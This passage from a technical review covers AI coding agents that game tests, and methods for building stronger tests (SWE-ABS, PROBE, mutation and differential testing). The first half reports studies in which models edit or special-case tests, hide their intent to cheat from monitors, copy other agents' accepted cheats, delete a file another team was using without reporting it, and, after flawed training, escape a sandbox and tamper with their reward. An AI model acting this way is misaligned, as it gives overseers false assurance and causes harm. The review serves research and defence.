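| "One-off" change | 5 | Make an order of 100 a special case, or edit the test |
| "Conflicting" change | 0 in one assertion and 5 in another | Return a different fee on each call, or edit the test |

In one task, the tests for Django required the same error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in a new type of object that counted as equal to any string, so both assertions passed.

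The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to 10 times. Their instructions were to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Even so, GPT-5 gamed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1's rate was 50%, o3's was 49%, and the average across eight models was 38%. Gaming was much rarer on the short puzzles, where GPT-5 gamed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

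All eight models date from 2025, so these rates do not describe current models. A few of the passes may also have been misunderstandings. One altered test required Django to prefer an outdated setting over its replacement, and Claude Opus 4.1 complied, explaining that this preserved compatibility with older code.

### Instructions and access to the tests

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models gamed the puzzles. With the conflicting tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest version asked the model to follow the specification and "pass all tests", which conflict when the tests are wrong. But GPT-5 and o3 still gamed more than 85% of the puzzles when the researchers removed "pass all tests". The strictest version lowered o3's rate only to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording helped much less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66%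 to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

When the agents could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate of gaming tests on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and preserved performance on those tasks. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, because Claude models gamed mainly by editing tests. Read-only access could not stop special-casing or tricks like GPT-5's object that compares equal to everything.

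Newer models have also ignored explicit bans. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Detailed prohibitions and a warning of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under a ban. Agents also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the evaluation. This shows that forbidding one shortcut can lead an agent to another, although these were not coding tests.

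Closing the loopholes may be more reliable. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that simple changes to the environment cut gaming by 5.7 percentage points without reducing task success. This was a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

### Why harder tasks matter

A rate of 54% on impossible tasks does not mean that an agent games 54% of its ordinary work. If an agent games only when it cannot pass honestly, then

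*share of tasks gamed = share it cannot pass honestly × share of those that it games*

Suppose an agent cannot honestly pass 10% of its tasks and games 54% of those, or 5.4% of all its tasks. If a better model cannot honestly pass 2% of the same tasks and still games 54% of those, the overall rate falls to about 1.1%. A falling rate on a fixed set of tasks can therefore come from greater skill, and the rate may rise again when people assign harder work.

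Thaman found that models that almost never gamed the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants. Thaman suggests that current training suppresses gaming only while models can still find an honest solution.

*ImpossibleBench* found the opposite, with more gaming on the altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. But no honest solution could pass any of the altered tasks, so difficulty affected only how hard they were to game. An agent may need to understand a large program even to game its tests.

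### Rates for the newest models

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It tested 20 models on tasks closer to ordinary work and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The figures below for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

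| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Many of the scenarios are not coding tests. Faisal describes three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Only the first closely resembles test gaming. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. That is a serious failure, but it is little evidence of whether the same agent would special-case a test.

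The average can also hide large differences between scenarios. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model would be far worse for a team whose work resembles the scenario where it always cheated.

The tracker supports the view that some newer models game tests less. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about an eighth of Gemini 3.8 Flash's on the same scenarios. The results for OpenAI's models suggest an even sharper drop. According to Forkast, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol's rate on Gray Swan's scenarios was 1.1%. But METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, and some of METR's would take people many hours. A fair comparison would run both models on the same long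 tasks.

### What a low rate means over 10,000 tasks

If its 0.8% rate held, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on 80 of 10,000 comparable tasks. A rate of 4.1% would mean 410 tasks, and 62.8% would mean 6,280. A team could not find the 80 by looking at failed tests, because when a model games a coding task, its code usually passes.

Honest mistakes could still be the larger problem for teams using the best models. Going by Wang and colleagues' results on SWE-bench, about 4.5% of the patches that passed the developers' full test suites were wrong. Those patches came from older agents, so the comparison is rough. But if a model games tests 0.8% of the time, better tests for ordinary oversights might prevent more faults than better protection against cheating. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, protection against cheating would be the higher priority.

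Multiplying 0.8% by 10,000 also assumes that the agents work under the same conditions as in the benchmark. An agent under pressure to finish an impossible task, or one that can see another agent's successful shortcut, may behave quite differently.

### Training rewards any way of passing

Developers train coding models partly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose ten attempts pass the tests, six by solving the task and four by hard-coding the values the tests expect. If the score depends only on passing, training rewards all ten equally. NIST warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from learning such unintended solutions.

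Special-casing can also work on many different tasks, while each honest solution has to fit its own problem. If a training task has faulty tests like those in *ImpossibleBench*, gaming may be the only behaviour that earns the reward. Tests that require a function name the task doesn't state, like the ones OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, could have a similar effect in training by rejecting honest solutions.

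A model may learn to form an idea of what its grader rewards and adjust its behaviour accordingly, rather than learning only a few tricks. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking and compares it with an image classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Both models look correct on the training data. A reward-seeking model could write sound code under a strict grader and special-case the tests under a weak one.

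Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how this happened in the company's own training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when no task had mentioned a reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and in April it paused changes to them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including exploitable scoring and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

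Differences in training may also explain why the rates vary so much between models. According to The Decoder, Britain's AISI concluded from its cybersecurity tests that how much a model cheats depends substantially on the details of its training, including training meant to make it behave well. Capability alone did not explain the results. If AISI is right, gaming will not necessarily fade as models improve, but developers can reduce it through training.

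### Gaming in training can lead to worse behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tested what else a model learns when its training rewards gaming. The researchers gave a model information about ways to game its tasks, then trained it in environments from Anthropic's production training. Once the model learned to game them, it also became severely misaligned in other ways.

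Further safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, according to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*. "Inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that gaming is acceptable, worked better. It removed nearly all of the blatant misalignment, perhaps because the model no longer learned to associate earning rewards with breaking rules. But it addresses the wider harm, and a team relying on tests would still have to deal with any remaining gaming.

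Anthropic followed this up in August 2026 by training a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had gamed or that reviewers had found exploitable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader.

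The same model before this training did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations, nor did several of Anthropic's public models, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. But the researchers chose all 80 environments for their flaws, so the model encountered flawed environments far more often than it would in normal training. The results show that such environments can cause this misbehavior, but not how much of the gaming in today's models they explain.

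In its later investigation of real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined across its production models over time. It suspects that better training environments caused the decline. However, its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did.

### Penalties can hide gaming

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its written reasoning mentioned a plan to cheat. A monitor that read the reasoning could detect gaming in coding tasks. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained heavily against it, the model kept gaming the tests and stopped revealing its intention.

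The incentive to hide a shortcut is similar to the incentive to take one. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning, and leaving it out lets the model keep the reward for passing. Vaid also cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, who found that models could learn concealment even when training penalized only their final actions.

Developers can cause this problem by mistake. Anthropic found that faulty settings had caused some of its training runs to score models on their written reasoning. If models openly discuss gaming less often, that is therefore weak evidence that they do it less often. Checks that compare the code with the specification are safer, because a model cannot pass them just by changing how it explains itself.

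Monitors that read the whole record of an agent's work also miss many cases of gaming. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on short puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor caught 65% of the 80 gamed tasks in the earlier example, it would miss 28.

### Copying a shortcut that others got away with

Many projects now use several agents that can read one another's work. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, tested whether gaming spreads among them. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test, but an agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

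When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission was marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
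|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One sentence in the instructions seems to explain why Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat to copy. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 Luna agents working alone cheated. With an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. A project that tells its agents "your change will be merged when the tests pass" could be giving them a similar signal.

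An accepted cheat seems to give other agents both permission to cheat and a demonstration of how to pass. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it "accepted", but many copied it even after a rejection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated. Warnings from honest agents did more to stop the spread. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

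The 94% figure can't be applied to ordinary projects because, as in *ImpossibleBench*, no honest solution could pass all the tests, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, but this effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

Gaming has also spread without a planted example. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and its exploit spread within 27 minutes. Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% of the agents did, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

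In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) tried to reproduce the copying in a code repository. He planted a test hack marked as approved and ran Claude Code on the project 200 times, but no run copied the hack. He concluded that the danger comes from a team's rules for accepting work, not from the code its agents read.

That result is consistent with Vaid's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude Code normally uses Anthropic's models, so a low rate is unsurprising, although Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more often than GPT-5.5. The planted hack may also have been less tempting than a real one. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but 11 of 84 written by the experimenters.

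Even with no copying in 200 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% if the runs were independent. And none of Mawer's 200 runs removed the hack, so the test it defeated would have kept passing.

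## Building tests from plausible wrong patches

Honest mistakes and code written to fool the tests both get through because no test checks the behaviour they get wrong. Adversarial test generation looks for that behaviour in advance by producing wrong code that the current tests accept, then producing a test that rejects it. Language models can now do both steps. This is easiest when a correct version of the code already exists, such as the developers' own fix, because that version determines the result each new test should require.

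Suppose the online shop has a correct shipping function, which subtracts the discount before comparing the total with 50 dollars. Its tests use orders of 10, 50 and 100 dollars without coupons. A model deletes the subtraction, and all three tests still pass. The model then writes a test that requires a 5-dollar fee for 60 dollars of goods with a 15-dollar coupon, which the correct function passes and the altered one fails. A tool could not have made the same deletion in the shop's original function, because it had no discount code.

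Some changes to a function's code don't affect what it does. For example, one version checks whether the item total is at least 50 plus the discount. It charges every customer the same fee as the original, so a test that rejects it is too strict. An adversarial method therefore has to distinguish wrong versions from correct ones that are only written differently.

### How SWE-ABS builds its tests

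Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, applied the idea to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote both the tests and the wrong patches:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, then writes new tests for as many unusual cases as it can find.
2. It looks through its own tests for details that only the reference patch has, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
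3. A program finds the code relevant to the patch by following variables from the lines that set them to the lines that use them. This is called program slicing. SWE-ABS follows variables only within the function or class that the patch changes.
4. GPT-5 adds tests for any relevant lines that the new tests have not run.
5. It writes up to two wrong patches for each task by altering the reference patch so that it behaves differently but still passes the developers' tests.
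6. Three language-model judges vote on whether each altered patch concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch.
7. If a wrong patch passes all the tests written so far, GPT-5 writes one that rejects it. If an equivalent patch fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

One task concerned an astronomy file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. The reference patch accepts the word in any capitalization. GPT-5's wrong patch accepts only "NO" and "no", the two spellings in the developers' tests, so it passes those tests but fails on "No".

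The vote is necessary because GPT-5's descriptions of its own patches are sometimes wrong. In one patch for the plotting library matplotlib, the description explained in detail how the handling of grid lines had been broken, but the code was identical to the reference patch except for a missing comment. When the researchers checked 100 altered patches by hand, they agreed with the judges on 98.

The main example is a task from Django, which can open the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database. The task was to pass the password to that program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. Their test used only a text password, so 25 agent patches passed without the conversion. The new test uses a number as the password, and all 25 fail.

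Few users would notice this fault, since most passwords are already text. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords. The requirement to handle them comes from the conversion in the developers' patch, and a reviewer without that patch might have been unsure whether the 25 were wrong.

### One accepted patch in five

The researchers collected 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. All of the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and the second-place agent moved to first with 65.4%.

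Yu and colleagues also measured how much each stage contributed. They counted a task as strengthened if the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed before.

| Tests | Tasks strengthened, out of 500 | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| After adding tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| After adding tests against wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

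For about three quarters of the strengthened tasks, it was enough to show a strong model the correct patch and ask for more tests, without using coverage or wrong patches. Targeting uncovered lines strengthened only 8 more tasks, and the wrong patches strengthened another 53. The earlier rounds had found nothing on those 53, so they were probably harder. But the last stage also gave GPT-5 more attempts at writing tests, so a fairer comparison would spend the same effort on another round of ordinary tests.

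The researchers also sampled 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, each passed by at least one agent, and SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 97 of them (65%). OpenAI's reviewers saw weak tests as the main problem in a far smaller share of the benchmark's tasks, under 10%. The two figures measure different things, because SWE-ABS needed to catch only one wrong patch from any of 13 agents for a task to count. Yu and colleagues also describe manually checking for overly strict tests only on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the 97 tasks may not have had weak tests to begin with.

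### What kinds of mistakes got through

Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause.

| Mistake | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 | Django required two permissions where one was enough |
| Incomplete fix | 35 | SymPy created the right type of object in one place but not in others |
| Wrong type of data | 7 | Django's numeric password |
| Unusual or empty input | 6 | The documentation tool Sphinx printed `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is not valid Python |
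| Off by one | 1 | The code checker Pylint looked one place too far along a list |
| Other | 4 | |

Only the one off-by-one mistake closely resembles the mutants that shift the edge of a comparison. Boundary mistakes make up 7 of the 100 even when all the unusual inputs are included. To resemble the other faults, a mutant would have to leave out part of a fix or follow a slightly different rule.

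A fault can behave like a mutant without looking like one, as Ojdanic and colleagues found for human-written faults. But the Django permission fault shows how tests based on the usual mutation operators can miss a fault. Django's administration pages have a button that saves a record as a new copy. The developers' fix replaced a check for permission to change records with a check for permission to add them, and one agent's patch required both. A mutation tool could replace the correct condition with "false", which hides the button from everyone. A test with an administrator who has every permission would kill that mutant and still accept the agent's patch. SWE-ABS produced a test with a user who can add records but not change them. Killing the usual mutants doesn't require such a test, because the correct condition no longer mentions permission to change records.

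All 100 patches had already passed the developers' tests, which may have caught most boundary mistakes, so these proportions do not mean that agents rarely make them. The table shows which defects the tests missed, but not whether those defects are peculiar to agents, because the researchers did not sort human-written patches in the same way.

### New tests that were too strict

SWE-ABS loosens its tests twice, but when the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found that 53 (10.6%) still had tests that required details of the reference patch. In one task, pytest, a tool for running Python tests, crashed when displaying a certain kind of data. The developers fixed the crash and also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, a change not requested in the issue. A new test required the text to be at most 42 characters, so it would have rejected a patch that fixed the crash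 but displayed the text in full.

The researchers revised or removed the offending assertions and recalculated the results, so the headline figures include the corrected tests. They also report that the tests for the other 447 tasks rejected 1,683 of the 11,041 patches, or 15.2%. The 53 tasks therefore account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections even after correction, more than twice their share of the tasks. Anyone who distrusts the corrections can use 15% as a more cautious estimate.

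The check also took a lot of human work. A team that used the same method but skipped the check could end up rejecting correct code on one task in ten.

### A more cautious design

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, first alter the reference patch, then ask for a new test only when an altered version passes the existing tests. Their tool, PROBE, makes some changes with 32 rule-based operators and others with GPT-5 mini, which has access to the existing tests.

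One Django task was to change the output of `escape()`, which converts characters with a special meaning in web pages into codes. Another function, `urlize()`, reverses the conversion before it turns web addresses into links. The developers updated both functions, but an agent called Trae updated only `escape()`, the only one the tests checked. PROBE altered the `urlize()` part of the developers' patch, and the tests still passed. It then generated a test that runs the two functions together, and Trae's patch fails that test.

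At least one altered version survived on 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). Rule-based changes survived on 50 tasks and model-written ones on 380. Of the 209 rule-based changes that survived, only 7 shifted the boundary of a comparison, while 55 replaced a condition with "false", although some rules could be applied in more places than others.

In a sample of 77 tasks with survivors, the most common weakness was that the tests used too narrow a range of inputs (56%). Other tests skipped part of the changed code, had weak assertions or did not account for the environment in which the code runs. The Django password task had this last problem, because its test never ran on a machine where the password variable was already set.

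Some survivors may be equivalent to the reference patch, so the 77% could be too high. A firmer figure is 42%, the share of tasks (211) for which PROBE produced at least one test that passes on the reference patch, fails on a surviving version, and clears two checks for excessive strictness. First, PROBE rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or changing the kind of loop, and discards any test that fails on a rewrite. A language model then screens the remaining tests. Together the checks removed 23% of the candidates. Only the language model could catch a test like the one for pytest, because every rewrite would keep the limit of 42 characters.

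The new tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading agents, about 8.5% of those that had passed. The researchers inspected 66 of the 329 and judged them all wrong, although they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere in the paper. Repeating the whole process twice gave 353 and then 312 rejections.

SWE-ABS lowered scores roughly twice as much as PROBE did on the agents that both groups tested. The agent that fell from 78.8% to 62.2% with SWE-ABS's tests fell only to 72.4% with PROBE's. SWE-ABS used a stronger model and began with a broad round of new tests for every task, so it may have caught more faults. It may also have kept more overly strict tests. Comparing the two sets of rejected patches would help to settle this, but neither paper does so.

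### Showing the model the tests

When models can see the tests, they are much better at producing wrong code that passes them. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave five models short Python problems with correct solutions and asked each model to add one subtle fault to each solution. An attempt counted as a success if the faulty code passed the basic tests but failed a much larger suite.

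Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a useful fault for 144 of the 164 HumanEval problems (88%) when given the basic tests, and for 20 (12%) without them. Only 4% of the mutants from mutmut, a rule-based tool, met the same standard. Generating each mutant with a language model took longer than with mutmut, but fewer were wasted. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini averaged 37 seconds per useful fault, compared with 54 for mutmut.

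Running the tests can partly replace reading them. When Gemini was told what had gone wrong and allowed up to two more attempts, it solved 161 problems if it could see the tests and 137 if it could not.

In the single-attempt experiment, 65 of Gemini's mutants across two sets of problems passed even the larger suite. One of the researchers inspected them and judged 49 to be real faults, 9 equivalent to the original, and 7 dependent on something the problem left open. The larger suite missed one real fault, in a function that counts how often one piece of text appears in another, because it never tried an empty piece of text.

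These functions are far smaller than a typical project, but the results are still relevant to test gaming because they show that a strong model can often read a weak suite and write wrong code that passes it on the first attempt.

### Two agents taking turns

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, a system in which two AI agents take repeated turns. One writes tests for a Java method, and the other plants one-line faults in it. The test agent receives a description of each fault the tests missed and writes a test against it. The other agent then plants new faults on lines that no test runs and on lines where the tests missed earlier faults, and the exchange always ends with the test agent's turn.

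AdverTest, using the DeepSeek V3.2 model, detected 67% of 200 human-written bugs from Defects4J. HITS, the best rival tool based on language models, detected 61%. EvoSuite, an older search-based tool, detected 44% even though its tests had the highest coverage.

On 50 of the bugs, the researchers used a weaker model and varied what the test agent learned between rounds:

| Information for the test agent | Bugs detected |
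|---|---|
| Surviving faults written by a model | 54% |
| Surviving faults from the rule-based tool Major | 46% |
| Only that some faults had survived | 40% |
| Lines that no test had run | 34% |
| Nothing, with no further rounds | 26% |

Concrete examples of wrong code helped detect 27 bugs, compared with 17 for a list of uncovered lines. Model-written faults helped detect only 4 more bugs than rule-based ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

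AdverTest worked from the corrected code, an advantage that a team with an undiscovered bug would not have. One bug in a chart library caused a crash when a block was wider than the space available. The developers fixed it by adding a lower limit on the remaining width. The second agent planted a fault by removing that limit, which recreated the original bug, and the test agent then wrote a test that exposed it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the advantage but argue that most planted faults are not in code that a fix added. They gave every tool the corrected version so that none would write tests that treat the faulty behaviour as correct.

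### Mutants for a named kind of fault

Meta uses a similar approach to guard against particular faults. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that starts from a description of a concern, such as an earlier privacy bug. A language model plants similar faults in the company's code, and ACH keeps those that the existing tests miss. ACH uses separate prompts to have the model judge whether each altered version is equivalent to the original and write a test that catches the fault.

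In late 2024, Meta applied ACH to 10,795 Android classes and obtained 571 new tests. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that selected tests by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% to be relevant to privacy. Many of the others were useful for different reasons, such as checking an unusual case.

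ACH has no reference patch and treats the code already in use as correct. This suits its purpose of catching later mistakes, but it would also protect any existing fault. Foster and colleagues believe the method would work for any concern someone can describe, although they tried it only on privacy. If they are right, a team could ask for the kinds of faults that seem common in model-written code. Command injection would be a natural choice, given the warnings Improta and colleagues found in models' code.

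### How model-written mutants differ from rule-based ones

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared several ways of producing mutants for 851 real Java bugs. The table shows results for two rule-based tools and for the researchers' own prompt with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers counted a mutant as coupled to a bug if at least one test that exposes the bug also kills the mutant.

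| | PIT | Major | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with at least one coupled mutant | 40.1% | 66.9% | 91.1% |
| Mutants coupled to the bug | 23.5% | 38.9% | 50.8% |
| Mutants that fail exactly the same tests as the bug | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| Mutants that compile | 100% | 97% | 77.6% |
| Duplicates | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Seconds per mutant | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.57 |

The model's mutants were more varied than Major's. They introduced 49 kinds of code element that the original programs had not used at those points, compared with 2 for Major, and more often combined several edits. But only 4% deleted the targeted code, compared with 15% for Major. That could be a weakness for imitating incomplete fixes, unless the prompt includes an instruction to leave out steps, as SWE-ABS's does.

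The first two rows make the model's mutants look far more realistic than the third does. A mutant that breaks a method completely makes nearly every test fail, including the one that exposes the bug, so it counts as coupled. The model was barely ahead on the stricter standard of failing exactly the same tests as the bug. Its average Ochiai similarity was still much higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.36 for Major and 0.23 for PIT.

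PIT's low score for coupled bugs is also hard to reconcile with Ojdanic and colleagues' finding that PIT's mutants exactly matched 65% of real faults. The size of the model's advantage may depend a good deal on how researchers choose and count the mutants.

All these measures of realism use bugs that people wrote, or very probably wrote, as the standard. Of the 851 bugs, 605 come from open-source projects between 2006 and 2019, before coding agents existed. The other 246 come from programming contests in the spring of 2024, when a few contestants might have used AI.

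Later work aimed explicitly to make mutants resemble past bugs. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang and colleagues give a model similar examples from a collection of 130,000 real bugs and their fixes, and train it on 13,760 mutants coupled to real bugs. One mutant made this way counts a table's columns where the original code counted its rows. The method produced a coupled mutant for 93% of the bugs, compared with 58% for the researchers' earlier prompt. But if agents make different mistakes from people, this training could make the mutants less like the agents' mistakes.

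### Can a model imagine the faults that models make?

PROBE provides some indirect evidence that tests built from plausible wrong patches can catch agents' mistakes. Its altered patches were made from the developers' fixes, without using the agents' patches, but the resulting tests rejected 329 patches that agents had written. Tests built from model-written alterations caught 317 of these. Tests built from rule-based alterations caught about 40, including the 12 that the first group missed.

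However, a test can catch a fault that nobody anticipated. SWE-ABS strengthened 190 tasks before GPT-5 wrote any wrong patches, so some of PROBE's tests may have worked simply because they tried more inputs.

Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost on the same ten agents. UTBoost uses the agents' actual patches to look for weak tests. It rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among PROBE's 329. The researchers take this as a sign that the two methods complement each other. But if UTBoost's rejections were correct, PROBE missed 115 of those 129 wrong patches.

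One likely reason is that PROBE alters only the functions that the developers' patch changed and discards any version that edits anything else. This excludes mistakes in which an agent breaks an unrelated function, yet most of the differences that PatchDiff found came from extra changes the agent had made. SWE-ABS has a milder form of the same limit, because its slicing stops at the edge of a function or class.

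Shared misunderstandings are less of a problem here than when a model writes tests from a request alone, because the model can see the developers' patch. A model that would have left `urlize()` unchanged can find the change in that patch and undo it to reproduce its own likely omission.

None of these studies measures how closely the imagined faults match the real ones. Researchers could measure this by collecting the agents' wrong patches for a set of tasks and counting how many fail exactly the same tests as one of the imagined patches. Teams can also use real wrong patches to build tests. When a reviewer catches one that passed the existing tests, the team can keep it and write a test that rejects it.

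## Finding defects when there is no correct version to compare with

SWE-ABS could show that a patch was wrong because developers had already written a correct one. A team working on a new issue has no such patch, so it needs another source for the results its tests expect. That source could be other programs written for the same task, rules in the documentation, the request itself, or the code as it was before the change. The tests will raise false alarms if the source is wrong and miss faults if it is incomplete.

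### Comparing several versions of a program

Differential testing runs several programs written for the same task on the same inputs. If two give different answers, at least one is wrong. Few teams would pay people to write the same program ten times, but a language model can do it cheaply.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, used this idea to look for bugs in programs that had already passed their tests. Their tool, TrickCatcher, works in three steps:

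1. A model reads the specification and the program, and writes a repaired version if it suspects a bug. It makes up to ten attempts, and TrickCatcher discards any version that fails the existing tests.
2. The model writes a small program that generates valid inputs. When the researchers asked for the inputs directly, 40% broke the task's rules.
3. TrickCatcher runs the original and the repaired versions on each input. If any version disagrees with the original, TrickCatcher takes the most common of the disagreeing answers as the expected result.

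Differential testing often treats a program as suspect when it deviates from the majority, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) does. Liu and colleagues avoid this because models often copy the original bug into their repairs, so the majority can be wrong.

One task was to check whether three numbers were 5, 5 and 7 in any order. A faulty program only checked that they added up to 17, which was enough to pass all four tests. A version that compares the sorted numbers gives a different answer for 5, 4 and 8.

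The researchers tried TrickCatcher on 366 human-written and 151 model-written programs, all of which passed their tests but contained a bug. The table compares it with an earlier differential method that uses majority voting. Both methods used ten versions of each program.

| Faulty programs | Bugs found by TrickCatcher | Its alarms that were correct | Bugs found by majority voting | Its alarms that were correct |
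|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, C++ (251) | 29% | 70% | 16% | 61% |
| Human-written, Python (115) | 29% | 78% | 23% | 70% |
| Model-written, Python (151) | 37% | 83% | 22% | 90% |

TrickCatcher found the models' bugs more often than people's. Majority voting with ten versions found both groups' Python bugs at almost equal rates, but with two versions it found 33% of the human bugs and 23% of the models'. So there is no consistent sign here that model-written bugs that survive testing are harder to find. A fair comparison would use the same tasks for both groups. Here, people solved contest problems and models solved short exercises, and their programs had passed different test suites.

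These results are from GPT-3.5. With DeepSeek-V3 and ten versions, TrickCatcher found 44% of the models' bugs, and 90% of its alarms were correct. With GPT-3.5, TrickCatcher averaged 5 false alarms on correct programs, while majority voting averaged 28.

Differential testing works best on a slip that a model makes in one attempt but not in another. If the online shop's function has `>` where it needs `>=`, a single correct version will give a different result for a 50-dollar order. But if every version wrongly applies the threshold before discounts, they will all waive the fee for 60 dollars of goods with a 15-dollar coupon, and comparing them will not reveal the defect. Such shared misreadings also weaken agents' own tests.

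### Checking rules over many inputs

Property-based testing replaces individual expected results with a rule that should hold for every valid input. A library generates the inputs. Hypothesis, a library for Python, generates 100 per test by default, and when one breaks the rule, it looks for a simpler input that also breaks it.

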